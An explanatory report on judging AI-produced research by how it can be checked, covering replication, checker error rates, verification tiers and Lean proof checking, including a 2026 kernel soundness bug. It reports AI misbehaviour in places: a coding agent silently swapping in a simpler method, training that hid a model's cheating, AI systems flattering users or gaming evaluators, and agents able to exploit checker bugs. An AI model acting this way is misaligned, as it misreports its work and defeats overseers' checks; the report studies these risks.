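# How the evaluation of AI-produced research should depend on the type of research

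## What is being checked, and what changes when an AI did the research

Evaluating research means deciding whether a proof, experiment, analysis or argument should be believed, and whether it was worth producing. Scientific journals and conferences do part of this through peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before it is published. Later readers do the rest by building on a result, repeating it or finding mistakes in it. These practices developed around research that people did slowly and published under their own names.

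AI-produced research is research in which an AI system did most of the work on at least one main step, such as the proof, the experiment, the analysis or the argument. Much of it comes from agents, which are AI systems that work on long tasks largely unaided, running code and searching the web. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one system that wrote complete papers for roughly $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous running. They also find that AI systems can often produce plausible work faster than they can show it to be correct. Human readers cannot closely examine that many papers either, so it matters what a given check can establish.

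### Four questions to ask of any research

Readers tend to ask the following questions all at once, but most checks answer only one or two of them:

- Did the work take place as described? An experiment may have used a different method from the one in the write-up, or may never have run.
- Is the work correct? A step in a proof may be invalid, or a program may compute the wrong quantity.
- Does the work support the conclusion? Accurate measurements on three small datasets do not justify a claim about all datasets.
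- Is the result new and worth having? The answer may already sit in an old paper, or may interest nobody.

Research can differ from its description without anyone intending to deceive. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave four machine-learning projects to agents running on 2025 models, and three of the projects failed. The plan for one of the failed projects was to combine two existing techniques in a new way. When training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. A paper that took its methods section from the plan would have attributed the simpler method's results to the planned one.

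A single paper can also do well on some of the questions and badly on others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, six days, and $3,000 of model usage. The agent had to design a signal that warns when the data coming into a type of prediction model no longer resemble the data the model relies on. It ran its experiments and supplied a script that regenerates every result. Kirgis and colleagues read its code and raw model calls and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented anything.

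Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference referee would, and gave it 1 out of 6 overall (a strong reject) and 2 out of 4 for originality. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was available. Nguyen called this inference "a huge leap". Nguyen had already answered the question in another way and knew that an AI had written the paper, which could have biased the scores. But such bias would not explain the criticism of the reasoning, because the agent's own AI reviewer had pointed out the same gap.

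In mathematics, we can count how many answers fail at each question. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database. Human graders could mark 200 of the agent's answers as definitely right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 solved the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 proved something true about a misread or badly worded version of the problem, often a trivial one. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions seemed new, but the team's experts thought that none would make a research paper by itself. The runs date from December 2025 and don't measure what current systems can prove, but the team's account of where the effort went may still apply. The slowest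 part of the job was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether the agent's answer addressed the intended problem, which took more effort than checking the mathematics.

### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the same numbers. Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding holds. Scientific fields use the two words in different and sometimes contradictory ways. This report follows the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which offers definitions for all fields.

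Reproduction mainly shows that a computation gives the numbers in the paper. It cannot show that the computation was the right one. Kong and colleagues note that AI-written code can run smoothly while implementing the wrong algorithm. Such code will give the same wrong answer every time. Replication can also expose a finding that was an accident of one dataset, because such a finding will often fail to appear in the next. But a failed replication is hard to interpret. The National Academies point out that the cause may be error, bias or fraud, or a real but previously unknown source of variation, and that telling these apart takes time and money.

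Success on one of these checks is a poor guide to success on the other. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that studies research practice, reported in 2026 that the two outcomes were only modestly correlated in SCORE, a project that evaluated 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the claims the project tried to reproduce came out precisely the same, and about three quarters came out at least approximately the same. About half of those it tried to replicate held up in new data, with effects typically less than half the original size.

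The two checks also require different resources, and AI widens the difference. When a study uses only code and existing data, an AI agent can provide a script that anyone can rerun, which needs only computing. Collecting new data from patients, voters or cell cultures still takes people, equipment and months of work.

### Evaluating the output and evaluating the process

Output-focused evaluation means judging research by examining the work itself, while process-focused evaluation means judging it by what the reader knows about how it was produced and who or what produced it. The philosopher Carlsmith draws this distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* with the example of a string theory textbook. A reader can check the book's accuracy by trying to follow the physics. A reader who cannot do that can still consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer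 review behind it.

Most judgements mix the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. A superintelligent Bob could invent it easily, so the story would be weaker evidence. Carlsmith also imagines an employer whose code review catches accidental bugs but not bugs an employee has carefully hidden. The review is still good enough if the employer has separate reasons to think the employee is hiding nothing. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on an assumption about the author.

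The harder it is for readers to judge the output, the more they have to rely on evidence about the process. Scores, experiments and proofs are easier to judge than arguments that people can only think through. But even good evidence about the process doesn't show that a result is right. Brian Nosek and colleagues distinguish trustworthy research from correct research in a framework that the Center for Open Science summarised when it appeared in February 2026. They call findings trustworthy if the research was done in ways that let other people detect and correct errors. They want readers to look for such observable behaviour and give less weight to prestige.

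### Why AI authorship weakens the usual signals

People who review a colleague's work can usually assume that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith argues that evidence of such intent is harder to get for AI systems, which may exploit an evaluator's biases or cheat in ways that earn good ratings. An output check designed for honest mistakes must then catch these problems too, and AI mistakes may also differ from human ones.

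Reputation is a weaker guide too. Readers rely on researchers having a reputation to lose if they publish a false result. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, states that human authors keep sole responsibility for correctness when they publish work done with automated tools. But knowing who is responsible for an error does not tell a reader whether that person went through the argument line by line.

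Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, observe that when rigorous proofs took painstaking work, mathematicians naturally spent it on problems their community found interesting. The existence of a proof was therefore some evidence that the question mattered. That inference fails once a machine can attempt hundreds of problems in a week. A publication record becomes less informative for a similar reason. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many papers that took little effort to produce, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

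Writing quality is the signal that has most visibly become less reliable. Klowden and Tao describe a "smell" that experienced mathematicians pick up from a proof before they check any of its steps. People with poor mathematical intuition tended to write proofs with enough surface faults to alert an expert. AI systems learn to produce text that looks like a correct proof, so their proofs can read flawlessly even when the argument is wrong. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) raises a similar concern about research papers in general, because a rough draft used to give hints about how much work lay behind it, and those hints disappear when every manuscript looks professional.

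There is large-scale evidence for this. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had written with the help of a language model. Among preprints posted from 2023 to mid-2024, more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue when authors had written without a model's help, but with a lower chance when they had used one. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

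The study does not establish cause, and its detection method misses text that authors have edited heavily. It also concerns help with writing, mostly from models that are now old, and not research that an AI system carried out. Within those limits, the result is about what one would expect if polished writing no longer took effort. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors and reviewers will rely instead on an author's pedigree and institution, which are also weak signals of a paper's quality.

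One advantage of AI research is that an agent can leave a complete record of its work, which human researchers almost never do. Feng and colleagues searched their agent's reasoning logs to make sure it had not copied three of its solutions from papers that already contained them, although they could not rule out that it had picked up the ideas during training. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) introduces Corral, a tool that turns such logs into graphs of reasoning steps and looks for patterns such as untested hypotheses and ignored evidence.

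Evaluators can also test the AI system itself. Carlsmith suggests training a system on physics problems of the easiest level and seeing whether its skill carries over to the next level, which people can still mark. The result gives some indication of how far to trust the system on problems people cannot mark. The method fails if the system is deliberately manipulating the evidence about itself.

### How to measure a checker

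Someone has to find out how good a checker is, whether it is a referee, a program or another AI system. This requires ground truth, which is the correct answer, known independently of the work being checked. The two standard measures are recall, the share of real errors that the checker finds, and precision, the share of its reported errors that are real.

Suppose a checker reviews 100 papers, of which 60 are flawed and 40 are sound. It catches 48 of the flawed papers (80%) and misses 12. It wrongly flags 4 of the sound papers (10%) and passes 36. Of the 48 papers that pass, 12 (25%) are flawed. If each flawed paper counts as one error, the checker's recall is 80% (48 of 60) and its precision is about 92% (48 of the 52 papers it flags).

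Both figures look respectable, yet a reader who trusts a pass will be wrong one time in four. The explanation lies in how many flawed papers there were to begin with. If *f* is the share of papers that are flawed, *r* is the recall and *a* is the share of sound papers that the checker wrongly flags, then the share of passing papers that are flawed is *f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]. The same checker gives very different assurance as *f* changes:

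| Flawed papers in 100 | Flawed papers that pass | Sound papers that pass | Share of passing papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 72 | 5% |
| 60 | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| 90 | 18 | 9 | 67% |

A checker that worked well on a few careful submissions may therefore work badly on a large number of low-effort ones, even if it is just as good as before at telling sound papers from flawed ones. Repeated submissions make the problem worse. This checker has a 20% chance of passing a flawed paper on a single attempt. If the producer can submit the paper five times and the verdicts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

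Recall alone can also mislead, since a checker that rejects everything has perfect recall. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' built-in AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and human experts also rejected both final papers. The agreement is encouraging, but the sample contained no good papers, so the investigators could not tell whether the reviewer was recognising poor work or would have rejected anything. A proper test needs both sound and flawed papers, and someone who already knows which are which.

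## Arguments for sorting research by how it can be checked

Testing a checker requires cases where the correct answer is known, and these are much easier to find in some kinds of research than in others. Anyone can check a published number by rerunning the program that produced it, but there is no similar way to confirm that a philosophical argument is sound. Several researchers have therefore proposed sorting research by how it can be checked, regardless of its subject.

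### Carlsmith's three classes

Carlsmith proposed this kind of classification in 2025, while asking whether AI systems could take over alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as people intend.

*Number-go-up* work has a precise numerical measure, and an evaluator mainly needs to know whether the number improved. The standard example is reducing a language model's error in predicting internet text. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is of this kind, and so is some safety research, such as work to reduce how often a model cheats on its tasks or flatters its users.

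*Normal science* covers fields such as biology, physics and neuroscience. Evaluators ask whether an experiment was well run, how to interpret the result, whether that interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. These questions are vaguer than whether a number went up, but experts have often come to agree on the answers. Carlsmith also puts mathematics and logic in this class, because people have been fairly good at judging whether mathematics is correct, even without software.

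*Conceptual research* is research that evaluators can check only by thinking and arguing, because neither experiments nor formal methods help much. It includes philosophy, forecasting the long-term future and some political debates. Such work may draw on plenty of data, and its questions may have factual answers. For example, a forecast about 2040 will turn out to be right or wrong, but too late for someone who has to act on it now.

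Natural scientists have a good record of making progress and agreeing about it, and Carlsmith offers two explanations. One is empirical feedback. Researchers can manipulate the thing they study and use new data to rule out some ideas and refine others. The other is formal methods, the kind of checking that mathematics and logic allow. Fields that have less of either seem to struggle more. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, some disputes in theoretical physics involve no testable predictions, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments. Philosophers often agree about which work is good, but much less about the answers to the big questions.

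This is an impression of the history of science, not a measurement, and normal science covers a very wide range. The SCORE project tried to replicate social and behavioural claims, all of them empirically testable, and about half failed to replicate. Social factors may also partly explain science's record. Some geologists could tell from indirect hints that continents move, while others changed their minds only after more direct evidence accumulated. A philosopher with a mistaken view may never encounter evidence that forces them to change it.

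The class of a piece of research depends on how it can be checked, not on the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could examine its mathematics and test its predictions, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. A question can also change class, because its class depends on whether a test exists when someone has to rely on the answer. Researchers discussed in the abstract whether AI systems might deceive the people training them, and could test parts of that discussion only when models became capable enough to experiment on.

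### Three classes or one spectrum

Some readers of the essay objected that the three classes are a distraction, because research simply lies on a spectrum from easy to hard to verify. Carlsmith agrees that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but thinks it is worth knowing what affects it, and that empirical feedback and formal methods are among the main factors. This is a good reply for anyone choosing a check, because learning that a claim lacks an experiment suggests designing one, while learning only that it is hard to verify doesn't suggest a next step. The critics are still right that the boundaries between classes are blurred. For example, a test score is a number, but deciding whether the test measures anything important takes interpretation.

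The alignment researcher Jan Leike has described a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) defines crisp tasks as those with clear criteria for success, on which experts reliably agree. Examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

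A task can be easy to judge even without a clear criterion. Almost everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, though few people could write down an exact rule for doing so. But on other fuzzy tasks people make systematic errors, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated safety research would involve many such tasks. Expert agreement is also an imperfect sign of correctness. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to give it up.

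*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), uses a finer scale. It ranks checks in eight tiers by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and whether an AI system can pass without the claim being true.

| Tier | Check | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step | Theorem proving |
| 2 | Tests that a computer can run | Coding |
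| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | Automated laboratories |
| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| 5 | A stand-in measure or a trained AI verifier | Agents that rerun experiments to improve a score |
| 6 | Human expert judgement | People working together with AI |
| 7 | Agreement between AI agents, or activity logs | Teams of agents |
| 8 | The AI model's own judgement | AI systems that grade AI work |

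The guarantee weakens quickly below the top tier. A program can pass a test even if it gets the right number through a wrong mechanism. A report can cite a real source accurately and still draw a conclusion that the source does not support. A trained verifier is a model, so another model can learn to fool it.

Ding and colleagues find that most research by language-model agents relies on tiers 4 to 8. Nine of the systems they examined ran a closed loop, in which results feed into the next step without a person involved. Only one of these, a materials-science system built before language-model agents existed, had outside validation within the loop. The sample is small and comes mostly from AI research. The two coders also agreed less often about autonomy than about which files a team had released.

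The ranking favors checks that the AI system under test cannot influence, so it places a trained verifier above a human expert. This order makes sense if the main worry is a system that learns to produce whatever its judge rates highly, but it is a poor guide to which check to use, because a higher-tier check often tests something narrower. For example, software can confirm that a cited paper exists and contains the quoted sentence, but judging whether the paper justifies the conclusion may require someone who knows the field.

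### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

AI-produced research is also likely to be better where results are easier to check. Developers improve AI systems partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this is easiest when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

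Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The verdict on the designs is itself a fuzzy judgement by one organisation's employees, so it is weaker evidence than a failed coding test.

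Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving quickly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training techniques still work but take longer. AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, but it is probably still improving fast.

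The two positions are compatible, since a gap can grow while performance improves on both sides. Even if Todd's forecast is correct, evaluation would still be a problem, because an AI system may become good at conceptual research before people can reliably tell which of its arguments are good.

For now, the gap means that work that is hard to check is also more likely to be flawed. In the earlier example, 20 in 100 papers were flawed to begin with, and about 5% of those that passed the checker were flawed. Suppose that 60 in 100 papers of a harder kind are flawed, and that the same checker finds only half of the flawed ones while still wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones. Then 30 flawed papers pass along with 36 sound ones, so about 45% of the passing papers are flawed. These figures are invented, but they show why a pass from the same reviewer can be much less reliable for an argument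 about the future than for a piece of code.

### Conceptual judgement inside ordinary science

Another objection to the three classes is that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual judgement. For example, some sources say nerve cells take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between them, while others say about 10. Repeating the measurements would probably confirm both numbers. Most likely, the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to leave the gap between cells, and people assumed that reabsorption removed it. If most of it drifts away instead, the measurement is accurate but isn't a measurement of reabsorption.

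Carlsmith agrees that normal science involves a great deal of conceptual thinking, but replies that the classification concerns how people evaluate an idea once someone has proposed it. This reply works for the neurotransmitter example, since biologists could test the suggestion that the chemical drifts away, but only after someone has noticed the hidden assumption. Until then, a paper reporting the shorter time could pass both reproduction and replication, and neither result would prompt readers to ask what the experiment measured. A field with plenty of experiments can therefore contain conceptual mistakes that its usual checks do not catch.

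If an AI reviewer reports that an argument ignores some possibility, a reader can usually check this by reading the argument, but has no similar way to confirm that nothing is missing when the reviewer reports no problems. AI systems that tend to flatter their users make this worse, because they may leave out objections they could have raised.

In response, Carlsmith compares getting good criticism from an AI with asking it for a new model design that makes training more efficient. People can measure the design it offers, even though they cannot know whether it has missed a better one. As long as the AI is not deliberately withholding ideas, getting good criticism from it should be about as hard as getting good suggestions in other fields.

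The comparison holds better for proposals than for reviews. When an AI system misses a better design, its users lose an opportunity, but the design they have still works as measured. When it misses a flaw in work it reviews, readers are left believing something false. An AI system's objections to a safety argument could therefore be useful even if its approval were very weak evidence that the argument is sound.

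Experimental research shares this difficulty with conceptual research, since no experiment rules out every alternative explanation. A proof assistant comes closest to an exception, because it checks every step of a formal proof and so can rule out invalid steps. In other research, evaluators can at least estimate how much a reviewer misses. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who cannot spot them unaided, and measuring how much better they do with AI help. The measurement is only a rough guide if planted mistakes are easier to find than natural ones.

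### Sorting claims instead of fields

If an experimental paper can rest on a conceptual assumption, its field is a poor guide to which checks it needs. It is better to sort individual claims. Ding and colleagues make the same point about research agents, because a single agent's output often draws on several tiers of their ranking. When an astronomy agent chooses where to point a telescope, follow-up observations can show whether it chose well, but no observation in the loop tests its account of what a spectrum means. Similarly, an equation that predicts new data well may not be the true physical law, because other equations may fit the same data. Ding and colleagues warn that a well-checked claim often lends credibility to an unchecked one beside it.

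Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose building this idea into scientific publishing. Their system attaches each evaluation to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper, and records how deeply the evaluator examined it. The levels start with a note on relevance and progress to checking a single step, running the supplied code, replication, and successful use elsewhere. Each level limits what the evaluator can say. Someone who has run the code can say that it produces certain outputs, but not that the finding holds in new data. Zong and Zhang accept that one set of levels cannot fit all sciences, and let each field decide what evidence it needs.

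Consider an invented example. Researchers report that a new training method cuts a model's deceptive answers by 30%, that it does so by weakening an internal representation the model uses when it deceives, and that future models trained this way will therefore be safer. A reader might file the whole paper under machine learning and ask for the code. That would deal with only a small part of it:

| Claim | Suitable check | What a pass leaves open |
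|---|---|---|
| The experiment produced these numbers | Rerun the code and compare the results with the logs | Whether the numbers measure deception |
| The method cuts answers marked as deceptive by 30% | Train several new models and use held-out questions | Whether the cut extends to other models and situations |
| Answers marked as deceptive really are deceptive | Have experts examine a sample, including answers marked as honest | Whether the model has learned to deceive in ways experts miss |
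| The method works by weakening the representation | Restore the representation and see whether deception returns | Whether other mechanisms contribute |
| Future models will be safer | Test the strongest existing models, then examine the argument for going further | Whether more capable models will behave in the same way |

The 30% figure has to be checked against chance. Suppose the original model gave 200 deceptive answers to 1,000 questions and the retrained model gave 140, a cut of 30%, or 6 percentage points. If the answers vary independently, the difference is about 3.6 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), so luck is an unlikely explanation. With 100 questions and a fall from 20 to 14, the cut is still 30%, but the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Even the larger test compares only two models. Training the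 same model twice can give different results, so the researchers would need to repeat the training as well as ask more questions.

The count of deceptive answers may not reflect deception, which is the counterpart of the neurotransmitter problem. In an experiment Carlsmith cites, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to display bad intentions in its written reasoning, and the training hid its cheating without removing it. A reader who counted only the visible intentions would have seen a large improvement. In the invented example, reproduction would confirm the fall in deceptive answers whether the model had become more honest or just harder to catch.

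The claim about mechanism is normal science because it makes a prediction that could fail. If the representation causes the deception, restoring the representation should bring back some of the deception. A correlation between the two would be much weaker evidence, since training changes many things inside a model at once.

Only the claim about future models is conceptual research, and even that can be partly tested. Researchers could apply the method to a series of existing models and see whether the benefit shrinks as the models become more capable. But extending the result from the most capable existing model to one that nobody has built still takes an argument, and reasonable experts could disagree about it. The prediction would be hopeless if the method did not work at all, so readers should be a little more confident in it if the paper's code runs perfectly and its 30% figure replicates,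 but most of the doubt about future models would remain.

### Cost, delay and errors that cannot be undone

Even when a claim has a suitable check, whether to carry it out depends on how long it takes and how much it costs. Some claims have a clear test that takes years. Carlsmith's example is a business strategy, whose success people can eventually measure in money, but not soon enough to guide many revisions. Experiments on AI models are usually much faster than experiments in biology, but can become very expensive if each one requires training a large model from scratch. Conceptual research may have an advantage, since people can evaluate an argument without waiting for lab results.

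Zong and Zhang suggest a formula for deciding which checks should come first. The priority of giving a certain claim to a certain person, for a check of a certain depth, is proportional to

(fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) / expected cost.

Fit is the person's competence for the task, and value reflects the consequences if the claim is true or false. Independence is lower when the person shares a laboratory, code or AI model with the original researchers. Marginal gain is what the check would add to existing evidence, so a first attempt at reproduction may score higher than another summary. The formula is a starting point, and pilot projects would have to estimate each term. One drawback of multiplying the terms is that a low score for neglectedness could push a widely examined claim down the list, even if a mistake would be disastrous.

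The amount worth spending on a check depends on the consequences of an error. Let *q* be the probability that a claim is wrong, *r* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on the wrong claim, and *C* the cost of the check, including any delay. If we ignore false alarms, the check is worthwhile when *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. If a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and the check finds 80% of errors, the expected saving is 8% of the loss. It then makes sense to spend up to $400 on the check if an error would waste $5,000 of follow-up work, and up to $400,000 if the claim would be used to justify a $5 million trial.

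The loss from an error depends partly on whether people can recover from it. According to Carlsmith, a mistake in research on making AI more capable may cause a training run to fail, but the developers can try again. If the mistake is in the case for believing that a powerful AI system is safe, they may find out only after the system has caused serious harm, and may not get a second attempt. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields later work corrects errors that were missed at first, which helps only if people can survive the errors in the meantime.

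Two claims of the same type can need very different amounts of checking. A 5% chance that a passing result is wrong may be acceptable to a researcher choosing next week's experiment, who will soon learn more either way. It would be far too high for a company deciding whether to release a system it could not recall.

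## Mathematical proofs, checked by machine and by readers

Checking can come closer to certainty in mathematics than in any other field, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable language. Most mathematicians still write proofs in prose and symbols for other people to read. AI systems produce both kinds of proof, often for the same theorem, and the prose version can be wrong even when the accompanying code passes every test.

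### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof spells out an argument down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that formal proofs have so many steps that people generally check them with a program called a proof assistant. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

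In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, Lean works out the object's type and compares it with the statement.

A small program called the kernel does this comparison. Nobody has to trust the rest of Lean, which helps people and AI systems construct the object. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a language model or a random search produced the proof. Someone who relies on it therefore needs to assume far less about the author than Carlsmith's detective, who had to consider how good a liar Bob was.

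Every proof starts from axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, they state that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent objects become equal once we ignore their differences. Users can add other axioms. They can also leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean accepts provisionally. A single command lists everything a theorem assumes, including any added axioms and any use of `sorry`.

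Proofs can also cite results from Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Human experts review what goes into it, which matters because a theorem's meaning depends on the definitions it uses.

Until recently, few proofs went through this process because it took so much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Mathematicians call this use of AI autoformalisation.

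### Buzzard's four questions

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to settle before concluding that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. He had AI-generated code particularly in mind.

1. Does the formal statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
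4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the matching problem with a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Setting *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the formal statement is false. It still compiles, because compiling only shows that a statement is well formed. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 would fix it.

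This mistake would soon be noticed, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents that are multiples of 4, a case Fermat proved himself, the proof could pass every machine check. Only a reader who compared the formal statement with the original theorem would notice. Google DeepMind's agent made the same kind of mistake on many of the Erdős problems.

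Comparing the statements is usually easy for someone who knows both Lean and the subject, but not always. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all of the important ones. The existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false. But a proof's existence is no evidence against a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove.

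Still, people need to read each statement only once. Epoch AI, a research group, uses Lean to mark AI solutions to 68 mathematical problems. Once people have vetted the 68 statements, a computer can judge any number of attempts.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows how often the presence of code can mislead. It contained 722 papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, and a reader who assumed it did would be wrong about 13% of the time.

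Compiling the code doesn't require judgement, but sometimes a large computer is necessary. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also runs AI-generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because such code could in theory delete files.

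Even code that compiles may prove something other than what it appears to. The author may have redefined a familiar term somewhere in millions of lines, so that a theorem with the right name has a trivial meaning. A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a short "challenge" file with the intended theorem, a "solution" file with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same theorem and uses only those axioms. People then need to read only the challenge file.

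When Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically run these tests on OpenAI's release. He had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

A few months earlier, a kernel bug had led Lean to accept a false proof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, recounts that on 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no gaps and passed the kernel. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

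The fault was in how the kernel handled certain definitions that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary definition for these. If the original had a parameter that its contents never used, the auxiliary definition omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. An author could use a meaningless expression as the parameter and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" on 28 July, and Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report.

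The usual safeguard is to run a second kernel written by someone else. The main one, nanoda, did check the expression that Lean's kernel missed. But a week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the false Collatz proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but only if users keep both programs up to date.

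The case also shows that the kernels' error rates can be multiplied together only for accidental mistakes. If each kernel missed one bad proof in 1,000, only one in a million proofs with accidental mistakes would get past both. But the flaw in the Collatz proof was hidden in an expression that one kernel never inspected and the other wrongly accepted. An author who searches for such an overlap will find it if one exists. A second kernel also adds little protection if it copies the design of the first. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was ported from the original.

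Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the bad expression. An author had to bypass that stage and send the definition straight to the kernel, but an AI agent that can write any code could do that. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and its other checkers, as AI systems became very good at finding them. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone explicitly asked it to.

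Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. This deals with bugs that nobody has found yet, which testing more programs cannot do. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic is inconsistent, although the guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code, in 175,187 files, but no paper explaining the argument.

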